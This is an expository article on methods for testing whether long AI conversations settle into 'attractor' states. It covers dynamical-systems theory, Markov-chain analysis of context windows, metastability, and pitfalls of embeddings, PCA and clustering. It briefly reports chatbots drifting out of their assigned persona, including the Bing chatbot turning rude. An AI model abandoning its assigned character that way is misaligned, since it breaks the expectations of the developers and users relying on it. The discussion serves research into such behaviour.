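# When Is a Long AI Conversation an Attractor? Methods for Testing the Claim

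## What an attractor is, and why the word is used of AI conversations

In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a surrounding region, stays in, and returns to after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble rolling inside it. Researchers also use the word for three behaviours that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can show over many turns. In the first, copies of one model talking to each other converge on a single theme, such as the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for the model Claude Opus 4. In the second, a chatbot drops the character its makers gave it and stays out of character. Cleo Nardo conjectured that this is an attractor state in the 2023 essay *the waluigi effect mega post*. In the third, a model that repeatedly paraphrases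 its own output starts to alternate between two wordings, which *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) calls an "attractor cycle".

### How a chat model produces a turn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the turn is complete.

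The number T is the sampling temperature. Suppose the highest-scoring token scores 1 point more than the runner-up. It is then about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and engineers call this limit greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, the same text always gives the same continuation, except when small numerical differences between machines change the result. At ordinary temperatures, two runs from the same opening can diverge at the first generated token.

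A chat model's default manner comes from training, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which enables it to play many characters. Further training then teaches it one character, the helpful Assistant. A developer can adjust or replace that character with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation.

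Before each reply, the software feeds the model the transcript so far, including the model's own earlier replies. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and when a conversation exceeds it, the software must drop or summarise older text. To make two copies talk, an experimenter passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had typed it. In both cases a model's output becomes part of a later input, and this feedback is the reason for comparing AI conversations to dynamical systems.

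### The vocabulary, on a one-line example

A dynamical system consists of states and a rule that leads from one state to the next. The state is everything that, together with the rule, fixes what comes next or, where chance plays a part, fixes the probabilities of what comes next. The sequence of states in one run is a trajectory. Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose rule is

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1.

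A run that starts at 0 goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. A run that starts at 10 goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Both approach 2, and the rule leaves 2 unchanged, since 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. The distance to 2 halves at every step, so x(t) − 2 = 0.5^t · (x(0) − 2). If a run at 2 is pushed to 2.8, it moves back toward 2, through 2.4, 2.2, 2.1, 2.05 and so on.

A state that the rule leaves unchanged, like 2 here, is a fixed point. It is the simplest case of an invariant set, a set that trajectories starting inside it cannot leave. The point 2 is also an attractor. Its basin, the set of starting states whose trajectories approach it, is the whole number line. The steps before a run settles are its transient. From 10 the run needs ten steps to come within 0.01 of 2, and from 0 it needs eight. Neither run ever lands exactly on 2, so "settled" means within a tolerance the observer chooses.

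A fixed point is not always an attractor. The rule x(t+1) = 2·x(t) − 2 also leaves 2 unchanged, but a run that starts at 2.01 goes to 2.02, 2.04, 2.08 and has passed 12 by the tenth step. An experimenter who started a run at exactly 2 would see no change under either rule, and would have to push the run away from 2 to tell the rules apart.

An attractor can also be a loop. Under x(t+1) = 3.2·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), almost every starting value between 0 and 1 settles into alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. In continuous systems, the counterpart is a limit cycle, a closed loop that trajectories reach from inside and outside (Rothman, 2022, *Nonlinear Dynamics*). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also uses the term for a step-by-step loop, calling the paraphrasing pattern a limit cycle of period 2.

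A strange attractor is harder to picture. Trajectories on it stay within bounds and never repeat, and two that start almost together soon lie far apart. This looks like a contradiction, since an attractor is supposed to draw trajectories in. Rothman resolves it by noting that trajectories converge *to* the attractor and diverge *on* it. The standard example, which Gustafsson (2018), in *Strange attractors and Lyapunov dimension*, also uses, is Lorenz's set of three equations for convection in the atmosphere. Two conversations on a strange attractor would share a territory and have little else in common at any given turn. (Scientists in the 1980s and 1990s reported strange attractors in brain, climate and economic data far too readily.)

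Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of an attractor, and Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) found no agreement on which is most useful. Milnor quotes a 1964 paper by Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert that used the word for attraction alone and treated stability as a separate property, whereas most later writers included some form of stability in the definition. Gustafsson's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) require three things of an attracting set: the rule maps the set onto itself, trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and trajectories from some surrounding neighbourhood end up in it. To be an attractor, the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same conditions.

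Minimality matters a good deal for text. In the halving example, every run enters the interval from 0 to 4 and stays there, but the attractor is only the point 2. "Polite English prose" is like that interval. Almost every chatbot conversation enters it and stays, simply because the region is so large.

The word also suggests a pull. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* describes evolutionary biologists who objected to "attractor" because they thought it implied a supernatural or goal-directed mechanism. According to the notes, the term only describes where typical trajectories go. The forum post *mapping llm attractor states* compares attractors in language models to the gravity wells that hold planets in orbit. The comparison illustrates the behaviour but could easily be mistaken for an explanation of its cause, which is still unknown.

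### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the outcome of a set of conversations an attractor is claiming that the conversations end up in a similar state, stay there, reach it from different starting points, and return to it when something pushes them away. The halving rule satisfies all four conditions, while each of the rules below satisfies only one.

| Rule | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
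| x(t+1) = x(t) + 1, with every run started at 0 | Runs end up alike: after ten steps all of them read 10 | One step later they read 11. A run started at 5 would have read 15. A push of 3 leaves a run 3 ahead for good |
| x(t+1) = x(t) | Runs stay where they are | Runs from 1 and from 5 never come closer, and a pushed run stays at its new place |
| x(t+1) = x(t) − 1, from positive whole numbers | Runs from every start get to 0 | They leave at the next step. Runs from 3 and from 8 are always 5 apart. A run pushed below 0 never comes back |
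| x(t+1) = n + 1 + 0.5·(x(t) − n), where n is the whole number nearest to x(t) | Runs return when pushed: a push of less than half a unit dies away, and the run rejoins its old course | The course climbs by 1 at every step, and runs from 0 and from 7 stay 7 apart |

Each row has a counterpart in conversation. Thirty runs from one detailed prompt may look alike at turn ten because the prompt set the agenda. A chat may stay on a subject only because the user chose it. Conversations with many different openings pass through an exchange of thanks and then move on. A model working through a checklist can return to it after an interruption while still advancing down the list.

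The claims partly overlap. In a system without randomness, a small push is equivalent to starting again from a nearby state, so if a run returns after small pushes, runs that start nearby would also join it. The claim about different starts adds something only when the starts are far apart.

Attraction and stability can also occur without each other in less contrived systems. *Attraction and Repulsion* gives a rule for a point on a circle under which every trajectory ends at 0, although a point that starts just past 0 travels almost all the way round before reaching it. The same notes describe a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 whose fixed points crowd together towards 0. A run that starts near 0 stays near it, but can settle at a nearby fixed point and never reach 0.

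Published uses of the word for language models rely on different properties of an attractor. The evidence in *the waluigi effect mega post* is that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned rude and that nobody had seen it turn polite again, which mainly supports the claim that a conversation stays in a state once it gets there. A reply in the comments concedes that "attractor" may be the wrong technical word, because the intended idea was a switch that can happen within a single token and is then permanent. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a loop contractive if, from some time onwards, its trajectory remains within one cluster of similar texts, so this definition also requires only staying.

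Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The final replies grouped by model, and the distance from each model's group to the nearest other group was greater than the spread within its own. When they repeated selected debates, the runs ended in comparable regions. These results support the claims that runs end up alike and that they do so from different topics, but replies at turn 20 can't show what turn 40 would look like. Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like basins" and say that the term is an analogy. Strictly, a basin is a set of starting states, and a region where runs end is a candidate for the attractor itself.

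Research on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, uses an even weaker criterion and does not need the word "attractor". *DeLoop* (2026) classifies an agent as looping if it repeats even one tool call and gets the same result. One such agent was counting clusters of servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times because it had not marked the server it had found, and marking the server would have ended the loop.

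### What resembles an attractor

Some patterns that look like attractors in a transcript have simpler explanations, such as a fixed habit of style. If a model praises its partner at turn 30 and praised it just as warmly at turn 1, there was no transient and nothing has converged. A reader raised this possibility about *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 collection of 30-turn conversations between copies of many models. The conversations took a similar course from prompt to prompt, so the reader suggested that "personality and preferences" might explain them better. Comparing early turns with late ones helps test this. Ko and Geiping found that their debates began in a shared region and separated by model over the turns, which counts against a habit that shows equally at every turn. However, the common opening statement could still have masked a habit for a while.

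A steady trend can also look like convergence. If replies grow by fifty words a turn, all runs will have similar lengths at turn 30, but none will have settled. At least in simple systems, step size distinguishes the two, because each step is half as long as the last under the halving rule but stays the same size in a steady trend. Real transcripts can combine convergence with a trend. In the same 2026 collection, an early training checkpoint of the open model OLMo kept repeating bullet points about safety policy while adding ever longer chains of postscripts. A reader would call that conversation stuck, although its length was still changing.

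A system can also settle somewhere only because an outside force holds it there. Adding an extra 1 at every step of the halving rule makes runs settle at 4 instead of 2, and removing it sends them back to 2. Someone who saw only the stretch at 4 might report an attractor there. Lu and colleagues faced this question when studying how models drift away from the Assistant character. They measured, inside the model, how Assistant-like each reply was in conversations where another model played the user. The content of the latest user message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in that measure, but only about 10 percent of the variation in its change from the previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, rather than on where the model was before. If so, much of the drift is a response to the user and would fade if the user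 changed the subject. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user was also reacting to the model, which weakens this evidence.

The last possibility is that the run was stopped too early. In one of the 30-turn conversations in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. A commenter pointed out that the other copy had replied with a question, so the exchange would have continued without the turn limit. The researcher had seen the announcement only once. Longer runs can also stop too early. Another commenter fed the small model SmolLM-135M its own output for 100,000 tokens at temperature 0.5 and tracked how uncertain it was about each next token. With a context of 128 tokens, the uncertainty stayed at an intermediate level for about 45,000 steps and then dropped to a lower one.

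## What counts as the state of a conversation

In the SmolLM run that changed after 45,000 steps, the model could read only the last 128 tokens at each step. With a longer context window, the same model at the same temperature would have been a different system, because its state would have included more tokens.

The state of a conversation must include all the text the model reads: the system prompt, the earlier turns of both speakers and the latest reply. The latest reply alone is usually not enough. Suppose two chats have both just reached the reply "Yes, exactly", one in a discussion of tax law and the other in a love story. Their next turns will have little in common because the earlier text is different. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the state of a language model as the whole sequence of tokens so far. It treats the last few tokens as only a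 "readout", something an observer extracts from the state.

The state doesn't need to include the numbers a model computes internally while reading, since the same model computes the same numbers from the same tokens. When two copies talk, each sees its own version of the transcript, with the roles swapped and perhaps a different system prompt, so the state consists of both versions and whose turn it is. For agents, *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes in the state all the information an agent retains between steps, such as its task, summaries of earlier work, code, files and the results of calls to other programs.

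Most published measurements capture less than the full state. Ko and Geiping, for example, computed a list of numbers from each debate reply. This list is an observable, a quantity measured at each turn, and it depends only on that reply. Two debates can reach the same point in a plot of these lists and then separate because their histories differ. If they were in the same state, they could separate only by chance.

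### Generator and update rule

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, divides a loop into a state, a generator and an update rule. The generator is the language model together with its instruction and sampling settings. At step t it reads the state X(t) and draws a text Y(t) at random. The update rule N then builds the next state:

Y(t) ~ P( · | X(t)),  X(t+1) = N(X(t), Y(t)).

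The experimenter chooses N. Kaplanski compares three versions, each of which can also cut the result to a maximum length.

| Update rule | Next state | What remains of the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Append | The old state followed by the new text | All of it, until a length limit cuts it |
| Replace | The new text alone | Only what the new text carries over |
| Dialogue | The old state followed by the new text, labelled with its speaker | All of it, until a length limit cuts it, with a record of who said what |

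Kaplanski inserted text into such loops to disturb them and concluded that their stability depends on the combination of model and update rule. An attractor found under one rule therefore needs testing again under another.

Under the replace rule with a fixed instruction, the latest output is the entire state. In one such task, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. In 20,000 generations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini ended up going back and forth between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. Since the word was the entire state, Gemini returned to the same state each time it produced ATTITUDE again.

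With so few possible states, Song and colleagues could also estimate the probabilities of individual transitions. They checked 140 groups of three words in the GPT-5 Nano data. For each group, the product of the transition probabilities around the loop was the same in both directions, within measurement error. This is consistent with detailed balance, the condition that every transition is as frequent in the long run as its reverse. Detailed balance rules out a steady one-way circulation through three or more states, but it allows alternation between two.

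### A growing transcript cannot return

Under the append and dialogue rules, if nothing is cut, every turn adds at least one token. The state at turn 20 is longer than the state at turn 10, so the two cannot be equal. The system therefore has no fixed points or cycles. A disturbed run also cannot return to its original trajectory, because the disturbance stays in the transcript. Bhargava and colleagues call this "shift-and-grow" dynamics and contrast it with the differential equations of classical control theory, where the state has a fixed size.

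A conversation's transcript keeps growing, so only a summary of it can settle, such as its topic, its tone or the embedding of the latest reply. Anyone who claims that a conversation has reached an attractor should therefore specify which summary they mean. Even when that summary stays constant, the underlying state can keep changing the probabilities of what comes next.

Verbatim repetition is a clear case in which the latest sentence doesn't capture the whole state of a conversation. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models texts made of one sentence or other short passage repeated up to 200 times, and measured the probability q that the model would continue the repetition at each token. For a typical token, the log-odds of continuing, ln(q/(1 − q)), rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies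 they were between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At 6, the chance of breaking off at a given token is about 1 in 400, and at 18 it is about 1 in 66 million. An observer who recorded only the latest sentence would see a fixed point throughout and miss how much harder the repetition had become to leave.

### What changes when the window fills

If old text is cut, a conversation can again return to an earlier state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) analyses the simplest policy, in which each new token pushes out the oldest once the text is K tokens long. The states are then all sequences of up to K tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens and K = 3, there are 14 states: 2 of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three. A run passes through the shorter sequences as the text grows, then moves only among the 8 of length three.

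The next window depends only on the current one and on chance, so the process is a Markov chain with finitely many states. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the same construction for n-gram models, which predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A large model has an enormous number of states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10^9632 possible one-token transitions.

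Which text the software cuts also matters. In Kaplanski's main experiments, the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, so the opening eventually disappeared, and inserted text was gone within 10 to 15 steps. Other software keeps the system prompt and drops or summarises older turns. The system prompt is then a constant in the rule, so two different prompts give two different Markov chains, which may behave differently in the long run.

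Many experiments stop long before the context window fills. Thirty turns of 300 tokens make 9,000 tokens, while Kaplanski's main model, gpt-4o-mini, has a window of 128,000. Results about full windows apply to such a conversation only if the experimenter imposes a smaller window or lets the conversation run much longer.

### Two limiting cases

Under greedy decoding, each full window has exactly one successor. Since there are finitely many windows, a run must eventually return to one it has visited before, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. This is true of any model, trained or untrained, so ending in a cycle is not by itself evidence about the model.

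The cycle also doesn't have to be an attractor. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, the window is three tokens long, and the next token is 0 if the window's sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Zekri and colleagues trained a miniature model on a rule of this kind. From 001 the windows run 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. The windows 010 and 101 alternate, and 000 and 111 each lead back to themselves. Every window is on a cycle, and none leads into a cycle other than its own. Changing the last token of 000 to 1 gives 001, and the run never returns to 000.

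The more informative questions are how soon a cycle begins, how short it is and how many starting texts lead to it. If each of GPT-3's possible windows led to another chosen at random, the number of steps before a run repeated a window would typically be about the square root of the number of windows, which has more than 4,800 digits. The finite number of states therefore does not explain why a model starts repeating two sentences after a few hundred tokens.

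If the model samples from its whole vocabulary at a positive temperature, every token has some chance of coming next, because the exponential in the sampling formula is never zero. Any full window can therefore lead to any other in exactly K steps, however unlikely, because the model can write the target's K tokens one after another. Zekri and colleagues use this to prove that the chain has a single stationary distribution, which gives the long-term fraction of time a run spends in each window. These fractions don't depend on the opening text.

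This is a problem for the claim that one model in one set-up has several attractors, such as a mystical one and a repetitive one. If runs stayed in each permanently, the long-run fractions would depend on the opening. Strictly, the only set of windows a run can never leave is the set of all full windows, which is as uninformative as "polite English prose", so the separate "attractors" can only be regions where runs stay for a long time.

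The same reasoning weakens the argument for permanence in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. The post argues that a rude line permanently rules out the polite character, who would not say it, while a polite line could come from a rude character who is pretending. But in a bounded context window, the rude line eventually drops out. The rude character lasts only as long as the model keeps writing new rude lines, and at every turn there is some chance that it will not.

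The theorem gives little idea of how long the opening of a run continues to affect it. In Zekri and colleagues' bound, the gap between the probability of any window after n steps and its long-run value is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. GPT-3 has about 10^9628 full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε is at most about 1 in 10^9628. With ε that small, the bound stays close to 1 for any run that could actually take place, so it rules out almost nothing. Real convergence may be much faster, but it depends heavily on temperature. The miniature model, with its window of three tokens, converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

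### What breaks the argument

The proof requires every token to remain possible, and many common samplers remove some. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one left. Chen and Wang call the text "locked" at such a position. They tested 150 repeated passages on each model. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked at every token through the last ten repetitions measured, compared with none under sampling from the whole vocabulary.

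Once copies of a passage fill a fixed context window, each further repetition takes the model through the same sequence of windows. If, at every step of this loop, truncation leaves only the token that continues the passage, the run will repeat the loop forever. A model can have many such loops, so truncated sampling allows several separate sets of states that no run leaves. A run may still not return to one of these sets after a disturbance.

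A transcript may not show whether a loop is locked. No loop locks at temperature 0.6 without truncation, yet 53 of 360 structured texts (such as tables and lists) that Qwen3-4B generated with those settings looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. With the developers' recommended sampler, which does truncate, 59 did.

A token that ends the conversation causes another problem. If the software stops when the model produces it, "ended" becomes a state that no run leaves. As long as the chance of ending stays above some fixed positive level, every run eventually reaches that state, so the long-run distribution puts all its weight there and doesn't describe the conversation before it. Truncation can make this state unreachable too. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that a decoding method that discards part of the vocabulary can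 produce endless text, even from a model that would always stop if sampled from its full vocabulary.

The argument also fails if a person or a web page supplies new text at each turn, because the conversation alone then no longer determines the probabilities of what comes next.

### Metastable sets

A metastable set is a region that a random process stays in for a long time but eventually leaves. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) defines "a long time" as a typical exit time much longer than the time the process needs to settle inside the region. The process settles as the distribution of positions, among runs that have not yet left, approaches a fixed distribution called the quasi-stationary distribution, which is the same wherever in the region the runs started. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) describes the metastable distribution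 as a kind of local equilibrium that comes before the stable one.

Once a run has settled in this way, its chance of leaving at any given moment does not depend on how long it has stayed. Exit times therefore follow an exponential distribution. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (2011) proves this result for finite Markov chains in a limiting regime.

Suppose a conversation in some region has a 2 percent chance of leaving it at each turn. The mean stay is then 1/0.02 = 50 turns. About 55 percent of conversations (0.98^30) stay for at least 30 turns, 13 percent for 100, and fewer than 2 percent for 200. An experimenter who stopped at turn 30 could easily mistake this region for a permanent attractor with some exceptions.

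If ten runs of 30 turns all stay in a state, that makes 300 turns without an exit. Assuming a constant chance of leaving, this rules out values above about 1 percent per turn at the 95 percent confidence level. The mean stay is then at least about 100 turns, but the conversations could still leave eventually.

The repetition data show that the chance of leaving may not be constant. Chen and Wang prove that, when tokens are sampled from the whole vocabulary, a loop has a positive chance of lasting forever if and only if its chances of breaking off at each future repetition have a finite sum. If the chance at repetition n is 1/(n + 1), the sum is infinite and every run eventually leaves. If it is 1/(n + 1)², the sum is finite and half of the runs stay forever, although each could have left at any repetition. The second case cannot occur once the context window is full if sampling is untruncated.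 There are only finitely many possible windows, so the chance of leaving cannot fall below the smallest value among them, which is above zero.

### Pullback attractors

Another way to define an attractor in a random system is to compare runs that have the same random inputs. Suppose we add noise to the halving rule, so that x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1 + e(t), where e(t) is a random number drawn at each step. No run settles at 2, because the noise keeps moving it. But the distance between two runs with the same sequence of e(t) still halves at every step. If they start 8 apart, they are less than 0.01 apart after ten steps, and they keep getting closer even as the noise moves them both.

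The point the runs converge on keeps moving, so they don't settle to a limit as time runs forward. Mathematicians instead fix the record of past noise, start runs further and further back, and look at where they are now. The set these runs approach is the pullback attractor.

For a language model, the noise is the series of random numbers that selects the tokens. An experimenter could give two conversations different openings, feed both the same random numbers and see whether the texts merge. Once the two full windows are identical, they stay identical. If the software lists the vocabulary in a fixed order and each random number selects a token by its position along that list, a low enough number selects the first token in both conversations, and K such numbers in a row make the two windows equal. With untruncated sampling, such a run is certain to occur eventually, so the pullback attractor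 is a single moving window, though the wait may be as impractically long as before.

A metastable set describes how long a conversation stays in one region. A pullback attractor describes whether the conversation's opening still affects it when the random draws are held fixed.

### Attractors across layers

Some papers use "attractor" to describe a process within a single calculation, before the model has written anything. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each transforming the numbers that represent the text. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, which share almost no wording, have nearly identical representations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Similar clusters formed at layer 19 for programming languages. They propose that the layers act like repeated contractions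 toward an attractor for each concept.

Here each step goes from one layer to the next, so the process ends at the last layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the model does not apply one rule repeatedly, although Chytas and Singh fit a single repeated rule as an approximation. They also suggest that the representation stays near the concept's attractor as the model generates more text. That is a claim about behaviour over time, and finding similar representations across separate prompts does not test it.

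## Turning text into a trajectory

Researchers who look for attractors in conversations usually convert each turn into numbers and study the path the numbers trace. Two techniques for this are both called "embedding". A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program, the embedding model, computes from a piece of text, so that similar texts get similar lists. A delay embedding is a list of successive past values of one measurement, such as the lengths of the last seven replies. Researchers use it in place of a state they cannot measure directly.

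In mathematics, an embedding is a smooth map that never sends two different states to the same point and whose inverse is also smooth. Delay embeddings meet this definition under certain conditions, but text embeddings do not, because conversations with different histories can end in the same reply. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* therefore does not claim that the space of text embeddings is the true state space.

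### Which text to embed

At every step of a loop, Kaplanski separately embedded the latest reply, the last three replies joined together, and the last 4,000 characters of the running text. The main results use the 4,000-character window. A reply is about 600 characters long, so each window keeps about 3,400 characters, or 85 percent, of the one before. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a window's embedding were the sum of independent contributions from its parts, consecutive windows would have a similarity of about 0.85 even if the replies were unrelated, and the overlap alone would make the trajectory look stable.

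The overlap falls by 15 percentage points with each further turn, so windows four turns apart share 40 percent of their text, windows six turns apart share 10 percent, and windows seven turns apart share none. Kaplanski omits pairs of turns up to three apart when counting returns to an earlier place, but the remaining pairs can still share up to 40 percent of their text. A long window can also make change hard to detect, because even a reply unrelated to the rest of the conversation alters only 15 percent of the text.

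Embedding single replies avoids both problems but creates another in dialogues. If one speaker asks and the other answers, the trajectory alternates between questions and answers, which looks like a cycle of period 2. Embedding each speaker's turns separately, as Kaplanski also did, removes this apparent cycle.

### Centring and calibration

Some small embedding models represent a text as a list of 384 numbers. Two random directions in 384 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√384, or about 0.05. If the embeddings of two replies pointed in random directions, a similarity of 0.3 would be extremely unlikely.

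But *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* notes that embedding models place texts in a narrow cone of directions, so even unrelated texts get high similarities. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and consists of a part of length 0.8 that all texts share and, at right angles to it, a part of length 0.6 that is particular to the text. Two unrelated texts then have a similarity of about 0.8² = 0.64, so two conversations that end up 0.64 similar are no closer than unrelated texts. An experimenter has to measure this baseline by comparing replies from unrelated conversations.

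Centring, which means subtracting an average embedding from every point, removes the shared part. Subtracting a run's own average also removes information about where the run settled, while subtracting the average over all runs at each turn removes any movement they have in common, including convergence to a shared theme. With few texts, centring also pushes similarities towards negative values. Two embeddings minus their average are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1, whatever the texts are about. For ten unrelated texts, the expected similarity between any two is about −0.11.

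*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* uses calibration instead. It fits an increasing function that converts cosine similarities into scores that approximate human ratings of sentence pairs. The method counts two texts as similar if they score at least about 0.65, a threshold that 95 percent of highly rated pairs reach. This limits how often it misses a real similarity, but not how often it counts different texts as similar, which is the error that would produce a false attractor. Because the function is increasing, it also preserves the ranking of pairs, so calibration cannot correct an embedding model that places dissimilar texts closer together than similar ones.

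### Reducing the number of dimensions

Kaplanski's main embedding model produces 1,536 numbers per text, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The plot shows only the first two directions, which in these loops typically account for 10 to 15 percent of the variance for short replies and about 25 percent for longer windows. Two points that coincide in the plot can therefore be far apart in the other 1,534 dimensions.

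A plot can also show structure that the process does not have. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed pure random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, and the k-th direction holds a share of the variance equal to

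6/(π²k²).

The formula gives a share of about 61 percent for the first direction and 15 percent for the second. The position along the k-th direction at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so the plot shows a smooth curve even though every step was random. The curve is a parabola when the first two directions are the axes. The formula describes very long walks, but the first share is also about 61 percent for a walk of 30 points.

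The walk does not slow down in the full space, but this curve is easy to mistake for convergence. A cosine is flat at both ends, so along the first direction the walk seems to leave one region slowly, cross over and settle in another. It covers about 16 percent of its range along that direction in the middle tenth of the run and only 2 percent in the last tenth.

PCA can produce apparent cycles too. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the "phantom oscillations" that Shinn reported in 2023, where PCA finds wave patterns in data that doesn't oscillate. Noise can cause them, and so can smooth change over time, which overlapping text windows have by construction. Typically, each direction has its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variance. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) argues more generally that methods like PCA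 optimise particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

PCA also doesn't depend on the order of the points. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) turned 28 literary and scientific texts into trajectories with one embedding per word. Shuffling the words leaves every PCA direction unchanged, because PCA only averages over points, so evidence about dynamics has to come from their order. Visits to the extremes of each direction bunched together more in the original texts than in the shuffled copies.

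High dimensions can also make a real pull hard to detect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a force that removes a fraction α of its distance from a centre at each step. In one dimension the walk keeps crossing the centre, but in very many dimensions it ends up staying about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths away, where the pull balances the noise. For α = 0.1 this distance is 2.3 step lengths, and two independent runs end up about 3.2 step lengths apart and never meet, although the same centre attracts both. An experimenter who waited for the runs to reach the centre, or each other, would miss the attraction.

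### Dividing the trajectory into clusters

An analyst has to divide the space into regions before saying that a run "stayed" in one. Kaplanski used k-means, which sorts points into a preset number of groups, here twelve, each around its own centre. K-means returns twelve groups even when the points form one continuous cloud. In a random walk, points close in time are also close in space, so k-means tends to cut the walk into consecutive stretches, and the run appears to stay in one cluster before jumping to the next.

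*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* looks for clusters of consecutive turns. A stretch of turns counts as a cluster if each text is similar enough to the one before and close enough to the centre of the stretch, with exceptions allowed for up to a set number of turns in a row. Unlike k-means, this method allows a run to have no clusters. However, the paper defines an attractor as the centre of such a cluster, so any stretch where the text changes little enough has an attractor.

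The right number of clusters is often unclear. Kaplanski summarized each of 14 experiments with five measures and applied three standard rules for choosing the number of clusters. The rules gave 2, 6 and 7, whereas the study distinguishes five kinds of loop.

Clusters may also reflect the prompt more than the loop. Kaplanski predicted which cluster each paraphrasing run would end in from its position at step 10. The predictions were 90 percent accurate when the training data included runs from the same family of prompts, and 60 percent accurate when it did not.

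### Takens' theorem

Delay embedding comes from physics, where an observer can often measure only one of the quantities that make up a system's state. Suppose the position of a pendulum is cos(t). A reading of 0.5 does not determine its state, because the pendulum passes that point once in each direction. A second reading from a quarter of a period earlier shows which way it is moving. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, use the same signal to show why the length of the delay matters. If the delay is very short, the two readings are almost equal, and a small measurement error can hide which way the pendulum is moving.

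Floris Takens proved a general version in 1981. Suppose the possible states form a smooth surface of dimension d that is limited in extent and has no edge. Let φ be a smooth, invertible rule that takes each state to the next, and let h be a smooth measurement of the state. Then, for generic φ and h, the map

s → (h(s), h(φ(s)), h(φ²(s)), …, h(φ^(2d)(s)))

is an embedding. In other words, 2d + 1 successive values of one measurement identify the state. "Generic" means that any exception disappears after an arbitrarily small change to the rule or the measurement.

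The number 2d + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Two surfaces of dimension d in a space of dimension m typically meet in a set of dimension 2d − m. If m is 2d + 1, that dimension is negative, so the surfaces typically do not meet. For example, a curve on a sheet of paper may cross itself, but in three dimensions a slight nudge removes the crossing.

Later versions of the theorem replace the dimension of the whole space with that of the attractor, which can be much smaller, as *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) explains. This makes the method appealing for conversations, whose full state is enormous. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the map preserves distances. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that the map may put close points far apart and distant points close together, which is a problem for any method that counts near-returns. *A First Analysis of the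 Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) adds that the theorem's conditions ignore noise.

### The conditions, applied to a conversation

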